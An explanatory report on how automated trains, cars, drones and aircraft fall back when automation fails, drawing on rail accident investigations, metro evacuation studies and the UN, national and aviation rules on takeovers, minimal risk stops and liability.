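Individual accidents are more informative because investigators can establish which part of the arrangement failed. Two of the five accidents below happened on lines where a driver was in the cab. They are included because automatic equipment was running or protecting those trains too.

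| Accident | Driver on board? | Harm | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, New Tram, 1993 | No | Over 200 injured | Automatic running |
| Washington, Fort Totten, 2009 | Yes | 9 killed | Protection of a halted train |
| Singapore, Joo Koon, 2017 | Yes | 38 injured | Protection of a halted train |
| Yokohama, Seaside Line, 2019 | No | 17 injured | Automatic running |
| Kuala Lumpur, Kelana Jaya line, 2021 | On one of the two trains | Over 200 injured | Return to human control |

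### Trains that ran into the buffers

Osaka's New Tram ran with staff aboard for its first ten years and switched to unattended operation in October 1991, according to Japan Trains Live. Two years later, a train failed to stop at the Suminoekoen terminus and hit the structure at the end of the line. Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers* reports more than 200 injured passengers and attributes the accident to a malfunction in the automated train.

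The Yokohama accident is better documented. On the evening of 1 June 2019, a driverless train with 25 passengers was due to leave Shin-Sugita, a terminus of the Seaside Line, but it set off backwards and hit the buffer behind it, injuring 17 passengers.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traces a driverless train's departure in the wrong direction to one broken wire. When a train turns round at a terminus, the wire carries a voltage that sets the motors to run the other way. On this train, the wire had rubbed against a steel edge until its insulation wore through and it broke. Without that voltage, the motor controller used the last direction in its memory, which was towards the buffer.

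A second flaw hid the first. The onboard equipment reported to the station that the direction had changed, but it took this information from a different circuit that was still working, so the station equipment let the train depart. Neither the train nor the station could detect that a train was running backwards.

In a fail-safe design, a dead wire would keep the train stationary. A Japanese transport ministry panel checked the country's other driverless lines and found that their trains do not run if such a wire breaks (MLIT, *「無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会」中間とりまとめ*, 2019). The Seaside Line then adopted the same rule. The Safety Board thought the flaw had probably gone uncorrected because the operator, the train's manufacturer and the maker of its control devices had never properly agreed on the basic design, and because nobody had adequately verified its safety.

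Three people were monitoring the line from its headquarters. Myanmar Digital News reports that they realised something was wrong only when the collision triggered an emergency stop, and that the train travelled about 25 metres. If it accelerated at 1 m/s², a common rate for a metro, the accident took about seven seconds, which is very little time for someone watching many trains on a screen.

A driver would have had a much better chance. The railway journalist Kiyoshi Umehara told grape Japan that a driver would have noticed immediately and stopped the train. A driver who took three seconds to react would have stopped it within 9 metres, 4.5 while reacting and 4.5 while braking at the same rate. The movement would also have been easy to notice, because a driver who has just prepared to leave is paying attention and can feel the train move the wrong way.

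The company resumed service with drivers on board, running about 60% of the usual number of trains and accelerating more gently on departure. Japan Today quotes the company's president as saying that buses could not replace the trains for much longer. The operator of a driverless railway therefore needs enough qualified drivers to keep some service going after it has lost confidence in the automation, though it may use few of them on an ordinary day.

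### Halted trains that the signalling lost

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control hit the back of a train that had stopped short of Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the track circuit under the stopped train had failed to detect it. A track circuit passes a current through the rails, and a train's wheels and axles change the signal that reaches the other end. Faulty modules produced a false signal that made the occupied track look empty, so the control system signalled the train behind to proceed.

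The operator in the cab was the only remaining protection. She appears to have applied the emergency brake when the stopped train came into view, but there wasn't enough room to stop. The Board also blamed the transit authority, which had developed a test for this kind of fault after a near-collision in 2005 but failed to ensure that maintenance staff used it. After the collision, Washington's operators drove by hand for fifteen years.

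At Joo Koon in Singapore on 15 November 2017, a train stopped about 10 metres behind another standing at the platform, then moved off again a minute later and hit it at about 16 km/h. The line was changing over to new signalling. The Land Transport Authority and the operator said a faulty trackside circuit had removed a software feature from the front train that should have kept other trains at a distance.

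In both cities the first train had halted safely, and in Singapore the second train had also halted safely at first. The danger arose because the signalling system could no longer locate a stationary train. A driver who stops a car on a motorway knows that the drivers behind may not have noticed, but passengers on a halted train depend entirely on the signalling and cannot tell when it is no longer detecting their train.

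### A manual train among automatic ones

The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur runs without drivers. On 24 May 2021 one of its trains developed a fault, and a staff member boarded it to drive it manually. In the tunnel near KLCC station, the empty train collided with an automatic one carrying 213 people. Malaysia's transport ministry concluded that the driver had set off in the wrong direction and that control-centre staff had not followed their procedures.

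Of the five accidents, this is the clearest case of a fallback causing the harm. The fault itself only took a train out of service. To recover it, staff had to do by radio and by eye what the signalling normally does, while passenger trains were still running automatically nearby. They also had less practice at this than drivers on a conventional line, who handle trains manually every day, so Bainbridge's irony applies here to a whole organisation.

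The risk is greatest while automatic and manually driven trains share a track. The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, requires trains that run unattended in depots to be physically segregated from all others. Outside depots it is less specific, saying that the railway should use equipment, operating rules and track layout to manage a train's move between an area run under GoA4 rules and one run at a lower grade. After Kelana Jaya, the safest reading is that automatic trains should stop running in any area where somebody is driving by hand, unless the signalling can still detect and protect the manual train. This will delay more passengers, but usually only until the recovery is complete.

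### When a train should not stop at once

If a train catches fire between stations, the usual rule on metros is to keep it running to the next station. A station has wide exits, lighting, staff, ventilation and a way in for firefighters. In a tunnel, passengers may have to climb down onto the track and walk through smoke past the burning train.

Stopping a burning train in a tunnel can be deadly. In October 1995 an electrical fire broke out on a crowded metro train in Baku. The train stopped in the tunnel a short way out of a station, and nearly 300 people died.

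The rule means that the train has to be fail-operational, not just fail-safe, for long enough to reach a platform. Metro stations are on average 1,376 metres apart worldwide, according to UITP, and 984 metres apart in Europe. At an average speed of 40 km/h, a train covers these distances in about 124 and 89 seconds. Its motors, brakes and control cables therefore have to survive a fire for about two minutes, and for longer on new suburban lines with stations further apart. An automatic system also needs to be able to override its default of stopping when a component fails, since a fire is quite likely to damage one.

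A fire at the station calls for the opposite response. In 2003, an arsonist set fire to a train at a platform in Daegu, South Korea. A second train pulled in alongside and caught fire, and most of the 192 people who died were on the second train. In Britain, an unattended train may not enter a station, tunnel or cutting where there is a known fire unless an authorised person permits it. Before the train moves, that person must record the suspected cause of the fire, that it poses no risk to the train, and that the train can safely continue past it.

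The right choice depends on where the fire is. The Office of Rail and Road's principles require plans that ensure prompt evacuation and the most effective means of escape. They do not contain the rule about running on, so the operator must work out which place offers the best means of escape.

The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, did prescribe a destination for a different alarm in its 2022 draft. If a passenger pressed the emergency alarm between stations, the train was to stop at the next station. Under the final version of July 2024, controllers direct the train to "the next suitable point (or station)". They can now choose an earlier stop if, for instance, the next station has been evacuated, but they have to make that choice while the train is moving.

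Two other changes gave operators more latitude. The draft required any line that did not operate around the clock, which meant most lines, to run an empty train along its whole length every morning. The final version requires this only after a break of more than 24 hours. The draft also allowed a train to restart after an obstacle alarm only if staff knew what had set off the detector, whereas the final version requires them to record only the suspected cause. This is probably realistic, since an animal or a blowing plastic bag may be gone before anyone can look, but it also means a train may restart when staff are unsure what caused the alarm.

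### Stranded between stations

Evacuations are much more common than collisions. STRMTG's *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), a presentation by the French state's technical service for guided transport, reports an average of 40 evacuations between stations each year over the past decade, and the number is rising. The examples include the RER A, a suburban railway with drivers, so the figure covers more than driverless lines. The largest evacuations involved several thousand people.

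A regulator assessing how well driverless lines handle degraded operation would learn more from evacuations than from crashes, because forty evacuations a year are enough to measure a change in the rate, while there are too few collisions to do so. If the true average fell to 20, a railway would see more than 30 evacuations in a year only about 1% of the time, so it could tell within a year or two whether it had improved.

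STRMTG gives several reasons to expect more trouble by 2035. There will be more driverless lines, longer distances between stations and larger trains carrying 500 to 2,000 people. The automatic control systems are also becoming more complex and need a lot of adjustment. Their safety fallback frequently stops trains in tunnels, according to STRMTG, and the systems' designers may count each of these stops as a success.

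STRMTG's presentation describes how the stop can become an emergency. When a train stands in a tunnel for more than 10 or 15 minutes, it gets hot, and somebody who panics or feels faint may pull the emergency handle to unlock the doors. If the train has completely left the starting zone at the station, pulling the handle begins an evacuation that the operator can't reverse. Neighbouring trains then have to stop too, because there may be people on the track.

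STRMTG advises passengers to leave the handle alone, wait, reassure others and use the call button if there is real danger. This is sensible for each passenger, but it only works if they believe that help is coming. Passengers sometimes leave the train without staff to guide them, often enough that UITP has published a collection of its members' experiences with these "spontaneous evacuations" on GoA4 lines.

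Under the British principles, recovering a stranded unattended train involves roughly these steps:

1. The train automatically reports the fault, and a controller decides whether it can continue to a convenient place or must stand where it is.
2. The controllers speak to the passengers. The voice link has to keep working, even without traction power, for as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last.
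3. If the train can limp to a station, it does so.
4. If it can't, the controllers stop other trains and make the track safe, and a team sets out.
5. Staff make the train incapable of moving by itself before anyone opens the doors, normally on the side with less risk.
6. The passengers walk or transfer to a safe place, and staff then remove the empty train.
7. A competent person declares the line fit for use, and the first automatic train goes through slowly.

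The British regulator sets no maximum time for an evacuation, and STRMTG says that an operator can only estimate how many people it will have to evacuate and how long this will take. If passengers leave through one door at a rate of one every two seconds, a train with 500 people takes about 17 minutes to empty and one with 2,000 takes more than an hour, not counting the time staff need to arrive or to help anyone in a wheelchair.

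The most effective measures therefore prevent the wait. STRMTG has drawn up 19 good-practice sheets with metros in mind. Twelve cover prevention, including more robust control systems and better technical knowledge among the operator's staff. Five cover managing an evacuation, and two cover limiting its effects and learning from it.

### Staff who stay on the train

Some operators avoid part of this problem by keeping an attendant on every train, even though their GoA4 lines meet the specification for unattended running. Researchers at RTSC, a centre that studies metro operations, found this practice at some metros and called it "Attended GoA4" in work they presented in 2015, according to Community of Metros.

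The researchers give customer service as an example of a reason to have attendants on a GoA4 line. Trains there could leave without them, whereas on London's Docklands Light Railway the attendant closes the doors and the train can't run normally without one. Attendants on a GoA4 line improve safety mostly in exceptional cases, when they can calm passengers, look for smoke and perhaps stop anyone from pulling the handle.

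It isn't clear how much having an attendant on board helps. One attendant cannot be in every carriage of a crowded train, and can drive it away only with the right training and recent practice. But because some GoA4 trains carry staff, any study that credits a line's smooth evacuations to its automation would first have to check who was on board. The researchers compared the number of operational staff with the number of stations and trains in service, which is a better guide than the line's grade of automation to how it would cope.

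### Beyond the fence

The best-known driverless trains on open track carry iron ore across a remote part of Western Australia, where Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system runs them at GoA4. According to *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019), the project satisfied Australia's rail safety regulator even though it had not solved every problem of watching an unfenced track. The company had a strong commercial reason to persist, because a train with drivers stops about three times on a typical journey to change crews, which adds more than an hour.

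These trains are a poor guide to passenger railways because few people are near the line and a halted ore train strands nobody. If it has to wait several hours for a technician, the main consequence is a late delivery. Degraded operation is still difficult, even in open desert. In May 2024 one of the driverless trains hit a set of broken-down wagons standing on the line, as moving trains had hit stopped ones in Washington and Singapore. Rio Tinto said that nobody was hurt.

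A passenger line through towns and farmland needs far more. Erskine and Milburn, railway engineers at the consultancy GHD, list what its drivers deal with besides driving, including trespassers, animals, lineside fires, floods, level crossings and track defects. The British manual of rules for train drivers is 948 pages long. Their paper also reports that the French national railway hoped to run fully autonomous trains by 2025.

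European work at this grade was still at the demonstration stage in 2026. Europe's Rail's *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026) gives 2030 as its target for GoA4 automation that railways could adopt at scale, and includes trams in the programme. Europe's Rail tested its prototypes on the Kopidlno line in the Czech Republic, where a limited GoA3 passenger service began running on tourist-season weekends in 2025, according to Wikiwand's *List of driverless train systems*.

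*D38.4* (Europe's Rail, 2026) reports on a simpler task, in which a train parks itself in a yard. In daylight and good visibility, the train's sensors consistently detected people at about 50 to 70 metres, and other trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 metres. Most of the objects they missed were far away or in crowded scenes. The sensors also raised false alarms about people standing safely behind the platform line and about trains on the next track in a curve.

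A train that takes one second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from about 33 km/h, which is ample for a yard. From 100 km/h it would need about 414 metres, roughly six to eight times the distance at which the sensors reliably detected a person. The false alarms would also matter more on a main line, because each one could stop a full train in open country.

Remote driving, which the European partnership has also tested, might shorten the wait after such a stop, since the nearest qualified driver may be an hour away by road. Connection delay matters less than it does for a car that needs rescuing at speed, because the train has already stopped and can move off slowly. At 30 km/h, the train travels 2.5 metres during a 0.3-second delay and needs about 35 metres to brake. But if the connection drops, the train has to stop again, perhaps on a level crossing.

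## How road law assigns the fallback

One company usually runs a driverless metro train, employs the control-room staff and is responsible for the recovery plan if the train gets stuck. On the road, these jobs may fall to the person in the driver's seat, the manufacturer, a fleet company or its remote staff. Legislators have to decide which of them must act when a car leaves its operating envelope, and who pays or faces prosecution if nobody does.

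### Ten seconds, then a stop

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, was the first binding international rule for cars whose drivers may stop watching the road. Governments adopted it in June 2020 for motorway-type roads at up to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes.

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If an envelope exit is known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. If the exit is unexpected, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects it. The warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't take over, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and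 slows down, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may start immediately and brake harder.

A car at 130 km/h that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels about 520 m before it stops. Debris often comes into view at a much shorter distance, so the regulation also requires the system to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or touching the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car warns them, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a takeover request. If the driver falls asleep, the stop could begin about 55 seconds after the last sign that they were awake (30 + 15 + 10). At 60 km/h the car covers about 900 metres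 in that time, but the delay may do little harm because the car is still driving within its envelope.

Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to be able to stop itself as a last resort, which SAE J3016 does not. The slowest drivers in the takeover experiments needed more than the ten seconds allowed to take over, but under this rule a slow response should usually lead to an unnecessary stop rather than a moving car with nobody driving it.

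### The rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of feature, but in June 2026 the vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two texts that cover automated driving in general, from cars to buses and lorries. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 has the same technical requirements, but each country must write them into its own law. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for the global regulation on 24 June, and three abstained.

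Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object. It fails only if more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

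*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules divide automated driving system features (ADSF) into those that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that don't (ADSF-2). The rules don't use J3016's numbered levels. Before an ADSF-1 feature hands over control, it must verify that the user is ready. If there is no user, or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition (MRC).

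This is close to the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, except that the UN rules require the last-resort stop and count it as reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC), so a manufacturer can no longer rely on the user alone.

The wording may still leave a gap. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, proposed an amendment to the ADSF-1 fallback. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, the amendment would require the car to go to an MRC whenever there is too little time for a safe handover. The aim is to avoid handing control to an unprepared driver. This is the right rule for debris that appears a few seconds ahead, because the takeover experiments suggest that distracted drivers perform worst in their first seconds of control.

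The same five sponsors want to change the test for whether a user is "suitably engaged" to take over. The adopted test includes touching the steering wheel and looking at a relevant area. They would replace wheel contact with being in a position to operate the controls, have the car check for glances at several areas, and require the user to have responded appropriately. The car would also give up control gradually, and take back full control if the user isn't driving safely. A demonstrated response would be better evidence than hands on the wheel, but harder to measure, since doing nothing can be the appropriate response on an empty road.

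### How a manufacturer proves it

Regulation 157 sets fixed times and braking rates. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver.

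How well this works for handovers depends on the evidence authorities accept. The regulation requires "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. An April 2026 proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, defined "sufficient" by the scope of the tests and removed references to the number of users and statistical methods for choosing that number. A separate proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their participant numbers and says they should not test only on engineers. Neither would set a minimum, so an authority could approve a feature after tests on too few drivers to show that failures to take over are rare. The mandatory stop reduces this danger, but it doesn't help when a driver takes over in time and then swerves into another car.

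British officials also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment, and vice versa. They asked whether to align the two parts, merge them or drop the assessment part.

The industry associations OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, welcomed both texts. They said the safety-case approach ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation, and that identical technical requirements would help countries converge. When the United States asked for comments on the draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

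A fixed 10-second wait makes little sense for a slow delivery vehicle with nobody inside, but outsiders can easily check a fixed number. Without one, people who want to know how long a particular car waits for its user will depend on what the manufacturer and the authority choose to publish.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

J3016 and many national laws use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which the fallback ends. The UN texts use "mitigated risk condition" instead, and the final edits in May 2026 changed the remaining uses of "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

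Critics had long objected to the older term. "Minimal" suggests that no available condition would be less risky, but J3016 doesn't require that. An analysis published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) suggested ranking the possible stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. It also proposed that J3016 define "attainable" and "expected" MRCs separately, because the kind of stop depends on the failure, the operational design domain (ODD) and the conditions.

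"Mitigated" is more accurate, since it means only that the risk is lower than it would have been. But read literally, it also sets a lower standard. Almost any stop is less risky than driving on with a failed sensor, so the word alone wouldn't rule out stopping in the fast lane. The standard depends on the rules and guidance about where to stop.

### Where the car may stop

In April 2026, the drafters disagreed about whether ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for the minimal risk condition than ADSF-1 features. A draft of the guidance implied that they could, for reasons related to the fallback user in ADSF-1. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain.

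SAE's position is more sensible. If anything, a car without a fallback user needs a better stopping place, because nobody on board can move it afterwards.

SAE's second paper, *ADS* (2026), covers what manufacturers must report. The regulation requires a report when a car fails to reach an MRC when it needs to. *ADS* points out that the regulation doesn't require one when the car reaches its MRC in an unsafe place, and doesn't define an unsafe place. The regulation also doesn't require a report if the car comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. *ADS* describes the text accurately without defending the omission, but the effect is that a halt counts as a success wherever it happens.

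The drafters postponed both questions. On the first, experts recommended leaving out a related explanation of how ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 would handle the fallback, because the group had not fully explored the differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under the replacement text they considered in July, the car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The text gives examples of where the car might stop, without ranking them: in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

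The July revision removed the passages about the chosen stopping place from the reporting provisions. It added situations where the system doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The group agreed to discuss later those stops where the car's location could have contributed to a collision before it moved away. Even that would leave out a car that blocks an ambulance without any collision.

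The guidance isn't final. The forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A second phase of work is meant to revisit the MRC, with final draft amendments due by January 2029. In September 2026 Canada proposed requiring the system to select an MRC as well as attempt to reach one. Britain listed open questions about the definition, the assessment of risk and what a car must do after it has stopped.

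Another part of Regulation 185 forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic, which might cover some bad stops. However, the proposed guidance explains this rule with examples from ordinary driving, such as joining from an on-ramp or waiting to turn.

### Police officers and remote staff

The UN rules are more specific about situations like the one on Interstate 280, where officers wanted a driverless car to stay behind them. Under the proposed guidance, an automated driving system (ADS) should have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents". Examples include orders to pull over, give way or not overtake, given by lights, sirens, speech or signs.

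An ADSF-1 feature can respond to a police officer's instruction by handing over to its user. For other cars, the manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive. GlobalAutoRegs describes a later version that also accepts switching off the automated driving system as an appropriate response if doing so enables one of these methods. These responses depend on the car recognising that an officer is giving it an instruction, or on the officer being able to reach the company.

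The first versions of the rules leave remote assistance for later. A British paper from October 2026 divides remote support into four categories: switching a feature off, managing a fleet, assisting and driving. It suggests agreeing on definitions first and then perhaps setting rules for what a car must do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. Missing remote support was the problem during the San Francisco power cut, so the omission is serious for robotaxis, though less so for private cars with a driver.

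### National laws

Type-approval rules specify what a vehicle must do, but not whom a court may punish or who compensates an injured pedestrian. National laws differ most on those two questions.

**Britain's** Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives. If a self-driving feature may need a person to take over, someone in the car is its "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. A takeover request starts a transition period, and the immunity ends when the user takes control or the period runs out. On journeys without such a user, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can recover the money from whoever was at fault.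 The government has aimed to bring the 2024 Act's main scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Germany has two arrangements. Under the first, set by a 2017 law, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver. They may take their attention off the road but must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer hold. The driver therefore has some responsibility for noticing that the car has left its operating envelope when the system fails to detect it.

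Germany's 2021 law requires each driverless car to have a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor need not watch the car continuously. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre for approval. It must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people. Once the car has stopped, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any steps needed for traffic safety. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries regardless of fault and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

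German law requires the car to check a person's approval against its own sensor data. This check would have been useful in Austin, where a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals, although a car that had already misjudged the bus might have accepted the approval anyway.

**The European Union** regulates the approval of driverless vehicles through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from March 2026. As adopted in 2022, it allows a remote operator to help the car but not to drive it. The car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Britain's railway regulator allows only a person to make a comparable decision.

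The EU has also limited approvals under its small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. In the recitals to a 2026 regulation, it states that large-scale deployment has become possible and describes automated valet parking as ready for large-scale production. Valet parking is an easy case for the fallback, because a car that stops from walking pace in a car park endangers few people. National law still mostly governs liability, but a revised EU directive requires member states to treat software as a product, so that an injured person can claim against its maker without proving negligence. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

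**China** published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a Level 3 user doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver can still intervene, but can use the system again only after restarting the car. A Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard therefore ranks stopping places in a way that the UN guidance doesn't.

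Since 2012, California has required automated cars to alert the operator to a failure and to be able to stop completely if the operator doesn't take control. The April 2026 rules set a 30-second limit for answering emergency services and let police issue notices for traffic violations. A notice is weaker than a fine, but the state controls the permit, and the freeway ban showed that a permit can matter much more to the company than a fine.

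The US federal government has mostly used recalls and guidance. It voted for the global regulation but has not made it American law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to begin incorporating some or all of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't. NHTSA (2025) proposed a voluntary programme with a section on how systems perform the fallback. The agency is collecting comments from July 2026 to July 2027 for new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on emergency responders, work zones and remote assistance. Federal guidance on the problems behind Waymo's recalls may therefore not come soon.

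| Rules | Who must act when the car can't continue | Who answers for a failure | Duties on remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver, then the car | National law decides | None |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | ADSF-1: the fallback user, then the car. ADSF-2: the car | The manufacturer, to the authorities; otherwise national law decides | Left for the second phase |
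| Britain | The user-in-charge, then the car; without a user, the car and its operator | The authorised company and the operator, to the regulator; the user after the transition period; the insurer pays victims | The operator must detect problems and respond |
| Germany | The driver at Level 3; otherwise the car and the technical supervisor | The keeper, through insurance; the driver or supervisor if at fault | Assess manoeuvres, switch the car off, contact passengers |
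| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The car | National law, with EU rules on defective products | May assist but not drive |
| China, GB 44721 | Level 3: the fallback user, then the car. Level 4: the car | Other Chinese law decides | The fallback duties fall on the car |
| California | The operator, then the car; without an operator, the car | The manufacturer receives police notices and can lose its permit; courts decide compensation | Answer emergency services within 30 seconds |
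| US federal law | No general fallback rule | The manufacturer must recall defective vehicles | Voluntary guidance planned |

### Expected to act, and liable

The crash in Tempe shows what can happen when the law holds responsible whoever the design makes the fallback. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The test operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation for neglecting to supervise the car, a task people are known to do badly.

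Britain's immunity largely prevents this for ordinary users while an authorised car is driving itself. It wouldn't protect a test driver like the one in Tempe, who supervises a car that isn't yet authorised. German law protects the user less, because the driver has to recognise obvious circumstances. That duty could be reasonable for a burst tyre or a blizzard, but it is harder to apply to a closed lane, which may be obvious to a driver looking up but not to one who is lawfully reading.

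The handover is a weak point even in Britain. Suppose the transition period is 10 seconds and a user needs 15 to take over. For 5 seconds the user can be prosecuted as a driver without being able to drive properly. This injustice may be rare, because the car should already be stopping by then and a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. Regulators could make it rarer by basing the period on people who are slow to take over rather than on the average user, or by ending the immunity only when the user takes control. The second option would give users less reason to respond promptly, but falling asleep could remain an offence.

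Road law handles compensation better than punishment. Someone hit by an automated car in Britain or Germany can claim from an insurer without first proving whether the software, the user or a remote assistant made the mistake. In most of the United States, the injured person may have to prove fault or a defect, and may need the company's recordings to do so.

People harmed by a halted car have much less protection than people harmed by a moving one, unless the harm comes from a crash into the halted car. A patient whose ambulance waits behind a stopped robotaxi would have to show that the delay made the injury worse, and a court might doubt that a stationary car had caused an "accident". Germany's supervisor and Britain's licensed operator have a duty to deal with the stopped car, but neither can do so effectively if the company has too few staff. Regulators could therefore make adequate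 staffing for a citywide failure a condition of the permit. Britain's railway regulator similarly requires an evacuation plan before trains run unattended.

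## Transfer to aircraft, ships and robots

A car or train that leaves its operating envelope can usually stop within a minute, though perhaps in a bad place. An aeroplane can't stop until it has landed, a ship with its engines off keeps moving with the wind and current, and a walking robot falls over if its motors lose power. The designers of these machines have had to find fallbacks that don't begin with switching the machine off.

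### Drones that lose their link

In the United States, someone on the ground must keep most commercial drones in view for the whole flight unless the operator gets a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine flights out of sight. Their operating envelope would be below 400 feet, at up to 87 knots (161 km/h), between take-off and landing sites with controlled access, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

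A person overseeing such a drone depends on a radio link. When the link fails, the drone has to perform the fallback itself, usually in three steps. It first holds its position in case the link returns. If the link stays down, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to its starting point and lands. If it can't get back, it lands where it is.

Holding is the closest a drone gets to a halt, and the drone can hold only until its battery runs out. A hovering drone may also be in the way of a helicopter whose pilot can't see it.

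Wind can prevent a drone from returning. Suppose a drone flies at 15 m/s through the air and sets out with a 10 m/s tailwind. It covers 5 km in 200 seconds but needs 1,000 seconds to fly back against the wind. With 18 minutes of battery for the whole trip, it would come down about 600 m short. The return fallback had therefore become unavailable before the link failed, while everything was still working. A drone can avoid this by continually checking that it has enough power to get home and turning back when the margin runs out. A returning drone may also hit a crane taller than its preset height, or fly back to where a boat was before it moved.

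Landing on the spot is quick, but a drone may be unable to detect a road or playground below. Controlled landing sites help only if the drone can reach one.

These steps also require the drone to determine its position. Jamming can block satellite navigation along with the radio link, so the event that triggers the fallback may also disable it. Software faults can disable it too. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link, and a software fault kept it from following its return procedure. It entered restricted airspace near Washington, and operators regained control from another ground station.

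European product rules require many small drones to have a predictable way to recover a lost control link or, if they can't, to end the flight with less risk to other people. The manufacturer chooses the manoeuvre. In America, the FCC's *Spectrum Rules and Policies for the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023) proposed access to licensed radio frequencies reliable enough for safety-critical control links. These frequencies would make lost links rarer, but drones would still need a fallback for when the link fails.

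Under the proposed Part 108, drone operators would have to report unplanned landings as well as loss of control, according to Crowell's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The record would then include a drone that followed its procedure correctly but landed in a garden. In this respect, Part 108 would improve on the UN road rules, under which a car that reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place need not be recorded.

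### An aeroplane that lands itself

Garmin's Autoland reverses the usual Level 3 arrangement, because the pilot flies and the machine is the fallback. Once activated, it takes full control, chooses an airport, tells air traffic control what it is doing and lands. Garmin designed it mainly for small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed, leaving passengers who can't fly.

Autoland's first emergency use came on 20 December 2025, in a 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200 flying near Denver. The owner had added the system ten months earlier, according to King Air Magazine. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that two pilots and no passengers were on board. The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. The plane landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and nobody was hurt.

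FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* explains that both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. Early reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, mistakenly described the landing as a rescue from pilot incapacitation, perhaps because the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

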